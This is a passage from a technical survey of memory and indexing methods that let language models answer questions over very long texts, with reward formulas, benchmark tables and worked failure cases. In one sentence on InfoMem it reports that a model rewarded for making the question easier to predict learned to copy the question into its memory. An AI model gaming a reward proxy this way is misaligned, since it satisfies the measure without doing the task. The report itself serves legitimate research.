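Training accounts for much of MemAgent's success. Without it, the same procedure beat a single call on long texts, but its accuracy still fell steeply with length, and on LongBench it helped little or made results worse.

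The trained system can still fail. In one example, it had to find the headquarters of the company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer. Long before Warrier's name came up, the model had filled its memory with the headquarters of unrelated companies, including a Canadian pizza chain. At chunk 289, it read that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai. It added Tata to the end of the memory, where the token limit cut off the entry before the city. A later rewrite linked Tata to Faridabad, a city from another company's entry. When the model read in chunk 433 that Warrier had worked for Tata, its memory contained the wrong city.

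The answer to another question is the younger brother of a guest star in a cartoon episode. At chunk 143, the model noted that Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of Bill Murray, but it dismissed this as irrelevant and soon dropped it. Chunk 215 then named Doyle-Murray as the guest star. ReMemR1 and MemReread address such late relevance by letting the model return to earlier notes or text.

### Learning when to write and when to stop

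Most chunks in a padded test contain nothing useful, but MemAgent rewrites its memory after every one. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Memorize and When to Stop* that MemAgent's memory quickly grew to the 1,024-token limit in a 512,000-token test. Their system, GRU-Mem, learns when to overwrite its memory. It is named after the gated recurrent unit, a component of older neural networks that does the same.

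At each chunk, the model gives a yes or no on whether the chunk is useful ($u_t$), a candidate memory ($\hat m_t$), and a decision to continue or stop. The memory becomes

$$m_t = \begin{cases} \hat m_t & \text{if } u_t = \text{yes} \\ m_{t-1} & \text{if } u_t = \text{no.} \end{cases}$$

After a "no", the program carries over the old memory word for word, so the model cannot damage it. When the model decides to stop, it answers immediately from its current memory.

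For example, the model had to find the 2014 population of the city where a certain Nazi regiment was formed. It answered "no" until it reached a passage that placed the regiment in Strasbourg, and then it saved that fact. When it later found Strasbourg's population, 276,170, it saved that too and stopped.

Training rewards these decisions as well as the final answer. Each yes or no earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A run loses nothing for stopping at the chunk with the last piece of evidence, 0.5 for stopping later, and 0.75 for stopping earlier, since it may lack something it needs. These rewards require labels showing which chunks contain evidence, which padded tests supply automatically but novels do not. When Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for the yes-or-no decision, the model went back to rewriting its memory after useless chunks.

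The table shows accuracy and time per question in seconds, averaged over lengths from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens.

| Task and model | MemAgent | GRU-Mem, reading everything | GRU-Mem, allowed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 7B | 76.07% (463) | 75.59% (284) | 76.37% (209) |
| HotpotQA, 3B | 63.87% (219) | 69.04% (212) | 65.33% (162) |
| Hardest test with many similar needles, 3B | 44.42% (165) | 91.41% (123) | 90.85% (68) |
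| Several needles asked for at once, 7B | 88.37% (420) | 96.43% (157) | 84.12% (109) |
| All values for one key, 7B | 81.70% (408) | 95.23% (153) | not tested |

With the 7B model, GRU-Mem was faster on HotpotQA but no more accurate. The large gains in accuracy came with the smaller model and on some of the needle tests. Stopping early saves the most time when the evidence is near the start. When all the evidence was in the first fifth of an 896,000-token text, GRU-Mem scored 78.12% in 455 seconds, and MemAgent scored 80.47% in 1,692 seconds.

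Stopping early lowered accuracy when a question asked for several items. Sheng and colleagues turn it off for questions that ask for every value, because more values could appear in the unread text. Stopping early is also risky in stories. In the NarrativeQA story where the plan to raid the Bad Bloods turns out to be a feint, a model that stopped after finding the plan would miss the part that reveals this.

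### Rewarding the memory itself

Two runs can both give the right answer and end with memories of very different quality. One memory may contain only the needed evidence, while the other buries it among irrelevant details that could mislead the model next time. MemAgent's reward treats the two runs alike. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, add a reward for how much the final memory $M$ raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y^*$:

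$$r_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\Big(\log P(y^* \mid q, M) - \log P(y^* \mid q, \varnothing)\Big).$$

Here $|y^*|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\varnothing$ is an empty memory. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 2% with an empty memory, 60% with a concise memory and 30% with a cluttered one. The gain is then larger for the concise memory ($\ln 30 \approx 3.4$) than for the cluttered one ($\ln 15 \approx 2.7$).

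Only runs with a correct answer receive this extra reward, and failed runs still get 0. Han and colleagues convert each gain into standard deviations above or below the mean of the successful runs on the same question, then multiply by 0.2. A successful run one standard deviation above the mean gets a total reward of 1.2, and one equally far below gets 0.8.

When Han and colleagues also rewarded the memories of failed runs, validation accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. When they rewarded memories for making the *question* easier to predict, the model learned to copy the question into its memory.

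Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained with this reward on 512 questions. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, accuracy rose from 16.4% to 19.5% on questions about collections of documents (10 more correct answers out of 329) and from 10.0% to 12.8% on questions about long conversations (14 more out of 500). Each evaluation ran only once, so the evidence that the reward helps is still weak, and the gains may not carry over to larger models.

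InfoMem looks only at the last memory and gives every step of the run the same credit. Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, instead estimate the value of each rewrite. Let $F_{t,j}$ be the score on chunk $j$ when a second, fixed model works on that chunk with memory $m_t$. The credit for rewrite $t$ is

$$MG_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T} \left(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\right).$$

If the old memory would give a total of 3.0 over the current and later chunks and the new one gives 3.2, the rewrite gets credit for the 0.2 difference, not for what the old memory already contained. For each rewrite, training then adds that rewrite's credit to the credits of all later ones, because a rewrite also affects those that follow.

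The test was to extract the tasks, methods, datasets and metrics in scientific papers, and the relations between them. Training cut the average memory from 202 tokens to 43 and raised the F1 score for relations from 15.5 to 26.5. MemAgent, trained on the same papers and paired with the same second model, scored 24.9, so most of the gain does not depend on the finer credit assignment. The method also needs a correct result for each chunk, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of chunks, so a text with 180 chunks would need more than 16,000 comparisons.

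### Capture and retention

To find out where a fixed-size memory loses facts, Li and colleagues ran MemAgent's procedure on Qwen2.5 14B without reinforcement learning and checked the memory after every chunk. Each chunk had 5,000 tokens, and the memory could hold up to 4,096.

Let $a_{i,t}$ be 1 if the memory for question $i$ after chunk $t$ contains the correct answer as a string of text, and 0 if it does not. For $N$ questions on texts of $T$ chunks, the two rates are

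$$\text{capture} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_t a_{i,t}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{\sum_i a_{i,T}}{\sum_i \max_t a_{i,t}}.$$

Capture is the share of questions for which the answer was in the memory at some point. Retention is the share of those for which it was still there at the end. (The paper's formula for retention leaves out answers that first appear in the last chunk. Retention above 99% on texts of only two chunks suggests that the actual calculation included them.)

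Capture stayed roughly stable as texts grew from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens, but retention fell to 57.9% at 112,000 tokens, 46.2% at 448,000 and 26.5% at 896,000. Accuracy fell from 62.2% on the shortest texts to 21.6% on the longest. The correlation between accuracy and retention across text lengths, including results from ReMemR1, was 0.98.

Li and colleagues conclude that retention is the main bottleneck. The stronger evidence for this is that retention fell a lot while capture hardly changed. The correlation between retention and accuracy adds less support than it seems to. Capture multiplied by retention is the share of final memories that contain the answer, so if capture is stable, accuracy has to rise and fall with retention unless the manager often guesses or fails to use the memory.

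### How small losses compound

A text of 896,000 tokens has about 180 chunks, so a fact from chunk 5 has to survive 175 rewrites. If each rewrite independently loses a fact with probability $\varepsilon$, a fact from chunk $t$ of $T$ survives to the end with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{T-t}$.

| Loss per rewrite | Fact from chunk 5 survives | Fact from a random chunk survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84% | 92% |
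| 0.5% | 42% | 66% |
| 1% | 17% | 46% |
| 2% | 3% | 27% |

A model that loses a fact in 2% of rewrites would look reliable in a short test, because the fact would survive five rewrites 90% of the time. Over 180 chunks, though, the same loss rate would produce almost exactly the 26.5% retention that Li and colleagues measured.

However, the loss per rewrite does not seem to be constant. The same calculation gives about 5% for texts of 112,000 tokens, 3% for 224,000 and 2% for 448,000. One likely reason is that some facts are more easily lost than others. A doubtful note may disappear within a few chunks, while a note that the model has already copied 50 times will probably survive the next rewrite too. Simple compounding from a short test would then predict too much loss on a long text.

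Lack of space can hardly explain the losses in this experiment. On the longest texts, the model wrote about 18,000 tokens per question, or roughly 100 per chunk, although the limit was 4,096 per chunk. In one example, the model was asked what the bathroom is south of. It recorded the answer, the office, at chunk 74, but lost it between chunks 91 and 95 and replied that there was not enough information.

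### Separate blocks of memory

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Multi-Head Recurrent Memory (MHM), divides the memory into blocks and rewrites only one per chunk:

1. The program chooses the block that has gone longest without an update. With four blocks, this simply means taking them in turn.
2. The model receives the question, the chunk and all the blocks, and writes a new version of the chosen block.
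3. The program keeps the other blocks exactly as they were.

The manager then answers from all the blocks. With four blocks, each is rewritten about 45 times in a text of 180 chunks. The method needs no training. The next table shows results at 896,000 tokens with a total limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Blocks | Tokens per block | Retention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 26.53% | 21.62% |
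| 2 | 2,048 | 80.68% | 49.22% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 73.96% | 49.74% |
| 8 | 512 | 87.50% | 55.47% |
| 16 | 256 | 96.25% | 51.56% |

Accuracy with four blocks stayed almost the same from 112,000 tokens (50.26%) to 896,000 tokens. On BABILong, a collection of reasoning tasks hidden in long texts, four blocks raised accuracy at a million tokens from 25.26% to 41.41%.

Fewer rewrites explain only part of the improvement. With a loss of 2% per rewrite, two blocks should raise retention to about 47%, but the measured rate was 81%. Copying between blocks is one likely reason for the difference. In the bathroom example, the model wrote "office" in one block and then repeated it in the others, so no single rewrite could erase it. The prompt may also have helped, because it includes an instruction to note where each piece of information came from, and MemAgent's does not. Li and colleagues did not test a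 single block with that prompt.

Letting the model choose the block did not help. When it picked the block most similar to the chunk, retention at 896,000 tokens was about the same as with four blocks in turn, but accuracy was 45.31%. When the model had to choose and rewrite a block in the same call, accuracy fell to 33.59%.

### How far the diagnosis holds

Accuracy tracked retention less closely in the results with several blocks. From 2 blocks to 16, retention rose by about 16 points but accuracy rose by only 2. Once most captured answers survive, something else limits accuracy. With four blocks, capture at 896,000 tokens was 69.16%, so the answer never entered the memory in almost a third of cases.

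Checking only for the answer string can also misclassify a retention failure as a capture failure. In the Strasbourg example, where the answer is a population figure, a model that recorded "Strasbourg" and then lost it would have no reason to record the population when it came up.

The opposite error is possible too. Li and colleagues describe a run in which the model was asked where Mary is. It noted that she had moved to the hallway, which was the correct answer, but called this unreliable because it did not fit the surrounding text. The note was gone four chunks later. The metric counts this as a failure of retention, although the model had misjudged the fact when it first read it. MemAgent's note about Bill Murray would count the same way. Another problem is that some of BABILong's questions have "yes" or "no" as the answer, and the string "no" is likely to appear in almost any memory.

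A larger problem is that the main baseline was MemAgent without its training. Li and colleagues include the trained version only in a chart of memory cost and loss of accuracy. Its scores from the original paper are much higher on the same kind of test:

| Qwen2.5 14B | 7K | 112K | 448K | 896K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block, untrained | 62.24% | 42.19% | 33.33% | 21.62% |
| Four blocks, untrained | 66.86% | 50.26% | 48.70% | 49.74% |
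| One block, trained | 80.47% | 81.25% | 79.69% | 75.78% |

The trained model did this with a memory of only 1,024 tokens. It was trained on this type of question, so its advantage may be smaller on other tasks. Still, a single block can keep most of its contents through 180 rewrites. The model's 75.78% accuracy also exceeds the 69.16% capture rate of the untrained model with four blocks, which suggests that training improved capture as well as retention.

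Yu and colleagues tested retention in the trained model more directly by placing one needed fact at the very start of the text and the other at the very end. At 448,000 tokens, the model had to keep the first fact through about 90 rewrites. The 14B model scored 85.94%, six points higher than when the facts were in random positions. GRU-Mem's results on HotpotQA also suggest that trained models lose little information through rewriting, since skipping most rewrites did not make the 7B model more accurate.

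Even without training, models differ in how many captured answers they retain. With a single block, Qwen2.5 32B retained 78.02% at 896,000 tokens, and four blocks raised this only to 81.91%. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, retained 35.71% with one block and 68.85% with four, so size alone does not explain the difference. Separate blocks are therefore most useful for a model that loses many answers when it rewrites its memory and cannot be retrained.

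All of these padded tests ask for facts that stay true throughout the text. *MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the released MemAgent 14B and six other systems on material that keeps changing, such as successive versions of Wikipedia articles and software. MemAgent did best, with an average accuracy of only 33.4%. Across all seven systems, accuracy averaged 47.5% on questions about the latest version of a fact and 21.0% on questions about earlier versions.

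Lee and colleagues trace most of the errors to what the systems stored or retrieved, and a smaller share to the final answering step. They also found that results depended on the number of memory updates. Larger chunks, which require fewer rewrites, generally helped on simple stories in which people and objects move. When a memory correctly replaces an old fact with a new one, it no longer contains the answer to questions about the earlier version.

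## Gist memories and summary trees that lead back to the text

When a fixed-size memory loses a detail, the manager cannot recover it. Some systems keep the original text available and use the compressed version as an index. A model reads the index to decide which passages to reread, then answers from the original text, so it can recover details missing from the compressed version. A compressed passage only has to indicate that the original might contain the answer.

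### ReadAgent

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts*, describe a system called ReadAgent that needs no training. (They are not the group behind *MINTEval*.) It has three steps:

1. *Choosing where to pause.* The model receives the text after the last pause, up to a limit of 600 words for shorter documents. After the first 280 words, numbered labels separate the paragraphs. The model picks the label where a break seems most natural, such as a change of scene. The text between two pauses becomes a page.
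2. *Writing gists.* A separate call shortens each page, and the program puts the page number in front of the result. The prompt uses the word "shorten" because "summarize" tended to produce restructured text that broke up the story.
3. *Looking up pages.* The model receives all the gists and the question, and replies with the numbers of the pages it wants to reread.

The program then puts the chosen pages back in place of their gists. If $p_i$ is page $i$, $g_i$ is its gist and $S$ is the set of chosen pages, the model answers from the sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$, where

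$$x_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ g_i & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

In parallel lookup, the model requests all its pages at once. In sequential lookup, it requests one page at a time, which takes more calls but lets it use what it has just read to choose the next page.

Preparing the gists adds a lot of reading. The model can read the text up to 2.1 times while choosing pauses (600 divided by 280), and then once more to write the gists. This reduces the total amount of reading only when people ask several questions about the same text. On QuALITY, which has about nine questions per article, ReadAgent with up to two lookups processed 20% fewer words than a model that read the whole article for every question.

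### What lookup recovers

Lee and colleagues tested ReadAgent with PaLM 2-L, a Google model with a window of 8,000 tokens. They define the compression rate as the percentage by which a text shrinks, so a rate of 90% leaves a tenth of the words. In the table, QuALITY scores are the percentage of four-option questions answered correctly. The other scores are the percentage of answers that a model judged to fully match the reference. ReadAgent could look up at most six pages, or three for NarrativeQA.

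| | QuALITY articles | NarrativeQA books | NarrativeQA film scripts | QMSum meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 4,122 | 70,619 | 29,963 | about 10,000 |
| Compression rate of the gists | 85.5% | 96.8% | 92.0% | 82.8% |
| Best result with retrieved pages | 84.9 | 53.6 | 52.1 | 44.6 |
| Gists alone | 77.5 | 55.8 | 54.7 | 45.0 |
| Gists with parallel lookup | 86.9 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 42.7 |
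| Gists with sequential lookup | 87.2 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 49.6 |
| Whole text in one call | 85.8 | too long | too long | too long |

On QuALITY, parallel lookup raised accuracy by 9.4 points. The model, questions and gists were the same with and without lookup, so the gain directly measures needed information that the gists had dropped. With lookup, ReadAgent scored slightly higher than the same model reading the whole article. GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, scored higher on whole articles (73.3) than with lookup (at most 72.1) or on gists alone (66.1).

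The gain from lookup is only a lower limit on how much the gists dropped, because it doesn't count details that the model failed to find again. On books, lookup added only 4 to 5 points, even though the gists were much shorter relative to the text and had surely dropped at least as much. The model probably often failed to find the right page, since it opened only about 1.6 pages per question.

Sequential lookup clearly helped on meetings, where it scored 6.9 points higher than parallel lookup while opening slightly fewer pages. Its advantage on film scripts is harder to interpret because it opened about three pages per question there, while parallel lookup opened fewer than two.

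Lee and colleagues also varied the page length on QuALITY, which changes how much the gists leave out.

| Maximum page length in words | Compression rate | Gists alone | With up to five lookups | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 81.8% | 78.9 | 86.8 | 7.9 |
| 600 | 85.5% | 77.5 | 86.8 | 9.3 |
| 800 | 88.1% | 76.2 | 86.3 | 10.1 |
| 1,200 | 91.4% | 74.0 | 85.7 | 11.7 |

As the pages grew longer, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with gists alone but by only 1.1 points with lookup, partly because looking up a longer page brings back more text.

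The gists also help a model choose pages. In one short story, an alien learns English from a patrolman through a helmet, and the question is how the alien learned it. The gist of the second page mentioned the helmet and the patrolman, and ReadAgent opened the first two pages and answered correctly. A system that retrieved the four pages most similar to the question missed the second page, and the model wrongly chose a handheld translation device as the answer. More generally, when PaLM 2-L could add only one page to the gists, its accuracy was 84.1% if it chose the page itself and 82.7% if an embedding model chose it.

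### Following a clue to the ticket

The ticket question asks for Ruth Amsel's destination, Ghent, which appears only in chunk 1, where Amsel is still an unnamed passenger with a bandaged hand. Suppose each chunk is a page, and the gist of chunk 4 is "Police arrest Ruth Amsel, the passenger with the bandaged hand." Whether lookup works then depends on the gist of chunk 1:

- "A passenger with a bandaged hand buys a ticket" leads straight to the right page, although it does not mention Ghent.
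- "Strangers buy tickets at the next window" may be enough, because a question about a journey gives the model a reason to look for tickets.
- "Brandt puts a violin case on shelf 14" gives the model no reason to open chunk 1. It could simply open every page of a four-page story, but not of a book.

If the gist of chunk 4 includes only the fact that police arrested Ruth Amsel, a model using parallel lookup will probably request chunk 4 alone and then have to answer without opening chunk 1. With sequential lookup, the model can read about the bandaged hand in chunk 4, find the same hand in the gist of chunk 1, and open chunk 1 next.

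In terms of the INDEX problem, lookup lets the late reader go first, by sending a page number and getting the page back. But this only works reliably if the gist indicates which page to request.

### MemWalker

Chen, Pasunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Walking Down the Memory Maze*, had earlier proposed an index in the form of a summary tree. Their system, MemWalker, builds the tree before it has a question:

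1. The program cuts the text into segments of 1,000 or 1,200 tokens, and the model summarizes each one.
2. The model summarizes groups of up to eight neighboring summaries (five for scripts), then groups of those, until a single node remains at the top.

When a question arrives, the model works its way down:

1. Starting at the top, it reads the summaries one level below, writes a reason for its choice and enters the most promising branch.
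2. At the bottom, it reads the original segment. It then either answers or turns back to the parent node to try another branch.

One question is why Ro, a young Martian, stopped thinking of the people on Mars as backward. The model chose the branch that mentioned Ro's dealings with people from Earth and opened a segment in which Ro was preparing for a fight. That segment did not answer the question, so the model went back up one level and opened the next segment, where it found Ro's change of mind.

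The model also keeps a working memory of text from nodes it has already visited, truncated to fit the context window. Without it, a model that opens a segment from the middle of a story may lack the context to identify the characters. Removing the working memory lowered accuracy by 5% to 13%.

The main tests used Stable Beluga 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and a context window of 4,096 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

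| Method | QuALITY | TV and film scripts | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running summary | 51.3 | 47.7 | 35.6 |
| Retrieved segments | 63.1 | 63.7 | 54.0 |
| One call, start of the text only | 56.7 | 62.7 | 59.4 |
| One call, end of the text only | 70.1 | 64.7 | 50.5 |
| MemWalker | 67.4 | 67.3 | 59.4 |

MemWalker beat the running summary by 16 to 24 points. It beat the best other method by little or not at all, and each test had only 101 to 306 questions. It came first on the longer texts in every collection, but by just one point on QuALITY and on scripts.

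The model turned back at least once on 15% to 19% of questions and answered 60% to 79% of those correctly, so it could often recover from a wrong turn. But weaker models navigated badly. Llama 2 Chat 13B scored 39.6% on QuALITY when it had to give reasons for its choices and 48.1% when it did not.

On average, the model read 63% to 69% as many tokens as the text contained, including summaries. This is a modest reduction, and it doesn't count building the tree, which requires reading the whole text once. The share should be lower for longer texts, because the path down a tree grows much more slowly than the text.

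Larger segments make the summary tree shallower, so the model makes fewer choices, but each summary leaves out more. Putting more nodes under each parent also makes the tree shallower, but each choice becomes harder. On QuALITY, segments of 1,000 tokens generally worked better than segments of 500. More nodes per parent also helped, up to a point. The flattest possible tree is a single list of summaries, which ReadAgent uses.

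### The dispute over trees

Lee and colleagues argue that a list works better than a tree. When they reimplemented MemWalker with PaLM 2-L, it scored 66.73% on QuALITY, compared with about 87% for ReadAgent and 70% for retrieving just one page. They also object that high-level summaries contain little detail, and that a model that has descended the tree to the start of a text may have trouble climbing back up to reach a related passage at the end.

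The reimplementation's score with PaLM 2-L is weak evidence about summary trees in general. Chen and colleagues got almost the same result, 67.4%, with a much weaker model. A stronger model should have done better, so the prompts may not have suited PaLM 2-L. In the reimplementation, 11.7% of searches never finished, compared with 8.6% in the original. These unfinished searches can't explain the whole gap between searching the tree and reading the whole article, because even if they had all produced correct answers, accuracy would have been 78.4%, compared with 85.8% for the whole article.

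QuALITY is also a poor test of the argument about distance. An average article fills only about six segments of 1,000 tokens, so its beginning and end are at most a few steps apart in the tree. Both the whole article and its list of gists fit in PaLM 2-L's context window, so using a tree has no benefit.

The argument about distance is more convincing for long texts, but it combines two separate features. ReadAgent shows the model all the summaries at once and lets it read several original pages side by side. MemWalker does neither, since it answers from one segment and the working memory. A tree could let the model open several segments and keep them all.

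*VistaTree* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it compares a list and a tree built from the same summaries. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model that can read images, groups consecutive page images by topic, summarizes each group and builds a tree from the summaries. To answer a question, the model either sees all the bottom-level summaries as a list or starts at the top of the tree and opens one node at a time. Either way, it can open several groups of pages before answering.

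The tests were MMLongBench-Doc, whose documents have a median length of 28 pages and a maximum of 468, and LongDocURL, whose documents have a median of 78 pages and a maximum of 149. The scores are F1 and also account for whether the model declines to answer. In the "rewritten" rows, the model revised each summary to make it easier to tell apart from its neighbors.

| Index | MMLongBench-Doc | LongDocURL |
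|---|---|---|
| List, original summaries | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| List, rewritten summaries | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Tree, original summaries | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| Tree, rewritten summaries | 42.1 | 38.5 |

The list scored higher in every comparison, by 1.4 to 4.7 points. This supports Lee and colleagues, but the difference is far smaller than the 20 points between ReadAgent and their version of MemWalker. Rewriting helped the tree most on MMLongBench-Doc, probably because a model choosing among neighboring nodes needs information about how they differ.

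The tree hardly saved any reading, because the extra steps offset most of what the shorter starting list saved. With rewritten summaries, the model read about 8% fewer tokens per question on LongDocURL than with the list, and about 8% more on MMLongBench-Doc.

### When the list of gists grows too long

A tree becomes useful when the list of gists no longer fits in the context window. The longest NarrativeQA book has 343,910 words. At QuALITY's compression rate, its gists would total about 50,000 words, many times more than PaLM 2-L could process at once. Lee and colleagues therefore used pages of up to 3,000 words for books and merged pages in the longest ones. This made the gists fit but left out more detail.

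In a tree, the number of summaries the model reads grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. If the text has $n$ segments and each node has $b$ nodes below it, the model makes about $\log_b n$ choices and reads about $b \log_b n$ summaries on its way from the top to the bottom. With 10,000 segments and ten nodes per parent, it makes four choices and reads 40 summaries, compared with 10,000 summaries in a flat list.

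But errors build up along the path. A model that picks the right branch 90% of the time will make all four choices correctly only 66% of the time, and otherwise has to turn back. A clue must also survive more rounds of compression. The bandaged hand has to appear in only one gist in a list, but in a tree it has to appear in every summary above chunk 1, or the model has no reason to follow that branch.

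Current context windows make this problem rare. At QuALITY's compression rate, a million-token window can hold the gists of a text of nearly seven million tokens. Cheng and colleagues designed the tree for clinical study reports of a thousand pages or more, but the longest document they tested had 468 pages. The list did better than the tree at every document length on LongDocURL and at most lengths on MMLongBench-Doc, so their results don't show the length at which a tree would start to do better.

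A tree may not need summaries. Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal (2026), in *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries*, arrange chunks in a balanced tree without calling a language model. Their program, NavTree, searches the tree from the top down by comparing the question with the text, using shared words and embeddings, and gives the model only original chunks. It did as well as the best method without a tree and better than the other tree-based methods, including a version of RAPTOR, a 2024 system that retrieves passages and summaries from a summary tree by similarity. The benefit of a summary tree may therefore come largely from how a program searches it. However, that version of RAPTOR used extracted sentences, so the comparison is weaker evidence about summaries written by a model.

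### Compared with reading the whole document

ReadAgent slightly outperformed direct reading when models were weaker and had shorter context windows. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt ReadAgent with two newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a gist of about 60 words for each page, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used parallel lookup to choose pages and read images of them. The table shows accuracy and the average number of input tokens per question, excluding tokens used in preparation.

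| Sonnet 4.5 reads | MMLongBench-Doc | LongDocURL |
|---|---|---|
| The original PDF | 52.2% (80,000) | 41.4% (150,000) |
| All the extracted text (best version) | 48.0% (27,000) | 59.5% (51,000) |
| Five retrieved pages (best retriever) | 53.3% (7,600) | 64.4% (7,400) |
| Gists, then chosen pages (ReadAgent) | 49.8% (11,000) | 61.2% (21,000) |
| Whatever it asks for, using six tools | 62.5% (20,000) | 65.9% (21,000) |

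The low PDF score on LongDocURL comes mainly from requests that exceeded a size limit and were counted as wrong. Ak and colleagues treat differences of less than about 3 points on the first test and 2 on the second as noise. By that standard, ReadAgent tied on both tests with the best way of giving Sonnet the whole document, and it used less than half the tokens. But retrieving five page images was at least as accurate and used even fewer tokens.

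The last row is for an agent that starts from a catalog of the document's sections, figures and tables, which layout software produces without a language model. The agent can search the text, read pages or open a single table, and decide what to do next after each result. It beat ReadAgent by 12.7 points on MMLongBench-Doc. Ak and colleagues attribute ReadAgent's lower score to missed pages and to gists that lose the details of lists and tables. Since ReadAgent also reads its chosen pages in full, a table entry missing from a gist matters mainly because it can keep the model from choosing the right page. The version they tested could not search again after a bad choice, and they did not test sequential lookup.

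Using an index lowers accuracy more when the model reads whole documents well. Cheng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 67.6 on MMLongBench-Doc when it read the full PDF and 56.8 when it used their list of summaries, which took about a quarter of the tokens. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the much weaker Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the summaries. Finding the right pages seems to be the main difficulty. On a set of 832 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 45.6 with the list and 60.9 when given exactly the pages that contained the evidence.

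Models can also do without an index. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) saved long inputs as files and let models search and read them with ordinary command-line tools. When a model's context reached a set limit, the model compressed its notes and continued. Compared with receiving the full input, accuracy on seven sets of long-text tasks changed by −0.4 to +40.0 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the texts were longer than Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens, which may explain part of its gains, but this explanation fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well because its window holds about a million. Both models have stronger successors that use long contexts better, so the advantage may be smaller now.

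Searching the text directly can also make up for a gist that leaves out a needed clue. A model that has read chunk 4 can search for "bandaged hand" and find chunk 1. This is less likely to work if chunk 1 describes the injury in other words.

A model needs a way to keep what it finds during a long search. In *DocAtlas* (2026), an agent writes notes that contain findings, page references and, where possible, exact quotations. It can recall these notes by topic, so it doesn't need to keep every page in its context window after reading it. Like gists, the notes lead back to the text, but the agent writes them after it knows the question.

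### Gists rewritten for the question

Most gists in this section are written without a question, so that people can reuse them. Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realize What Matters* that such summaries drop clues that only the question would make important. Their example is the question of how many people Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay. The log of the ship *Demeter* lists nine people aboard, and in his last entry the captain writes that he plans to tie his own hands to the wheel. A newspaper later reports an unidentified body lashed to the helm. A reader needs both documents to count the captain among the dead. RAPTOR's summaries dropped the size of the crew and the names of the dead sailors, and ReadAgent failed on the question too.

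The R3Con system writes a short note on each document in two rounds, tailoring the notes to the question. In the second round, the model rereads each original document together with the first-round notes on all the others. For the ticket question, the first note on chunk 4 would identify Ruth Amsel as the passenger with the bandaged hand. When the model rereads chunk 1 with that note, it can recognize that the ticket to Ghent matters. R3Con then extracts the relevant facts into a table or other structure, and a coding agent answers the question using this structure and the notes.

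They compared the systems on two sets of questions about large document collections, using the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The scores are the percentage of correct answers.

| System | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| ReadAgent | 37.2 | 24.5 |
| R3Con without the notes | 52.6 | 24.0 |
| R3Con | 70.6 | 37.4 |

The notes account for 18 points on CorpusQA and 13.5 on Loong. On CorpusQA, R3Con did about as well as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at about a quarter of the cost. Claude Code scored 70% using the larger Claude Sonnet 5, with all the documents in a folder. But R3Con's notes are useful for only one question, so it has to read the whole collection again for the next one.

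## Recovering details whose importance appears later

Rereading a text with notes from a first reading, as R3Con does, is a response to a general weakness of reading once. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, set out the argument behind it, which has three premises:

1. A reader that takes chunks in order decides what to keep from the question, its memory and the current chunk.
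2. Whether a detail matters can depend on text that comes later.
3. The memory is too small to hold every detail that might turn out to matter.

A single pass will therefore sometimes discard something it needs. The first premise is true by design, and the third follows from the lower bounds for one-pass reading. Shi and colleagues conclude that better rules for updating the memory cannot solve the problem alone. That conclusion holds in the worst case, but a reader can often keep a detail that might matter later. Such details cause a problem only when there are more of them than the memory can hold, or when nothing prompts the reader to keep them.

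The second premise is true of some questions, but it is hard to say how many. For *CoEM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had annotators trace the evidence for 128 questions from each of three multi-hop collections, padded to 800 documents. In 32% to 45% of the questions, a needed fact came in an earlier chunk than the fact that connected it to the question. However, the documents were shuffled, which could explain these rates by itself. When a question needs two passages, a random order puts the connecting passage second about half the time. The rates are therefore little evidence of how often early details become relevant later in a novel or a case file.

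### Three causes that look alike

Suppose a model reads in chunk 4 of the left-luggage story that Ruth Amsel is the passenger with the bandaged hand, but its memory contains no destination. The destination could be missing for three reasons.

| Cause | Where the destination is now | What would recover it |
|---|---|---|
| The reader noted "Ghent" at chunk 1 and overwrote it at chunk 3 | In an earlier memory and in the text | Searching earlier memories, or rereading |
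| The reader never noted it | Only in the text | Rereading, or searching the text |
| A later chunk gives it | In text the reader has not reached | Reading on |

The current memory is the same in all three cases, so the reader cannot tell which remedy it needs. The text may also never mention the destination. Ji and colleagues argue that this uncertainty leads models to search too early and fill their memories with irrelevant results. At the end of the text, the reader can at least rule out the third case.

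### Searching earlier memories

ReMemR1, the system that Shi and colleagues propose, addresses overwriting. It works like MemAgent, except that the program saves every version of the memory and the model can search them. At each chunk, the model writes a new memory $m_t$ and a search query $s_t$. The program finds the earlier memory that contains the largest share of the query's words and supplies it with the next chunk:

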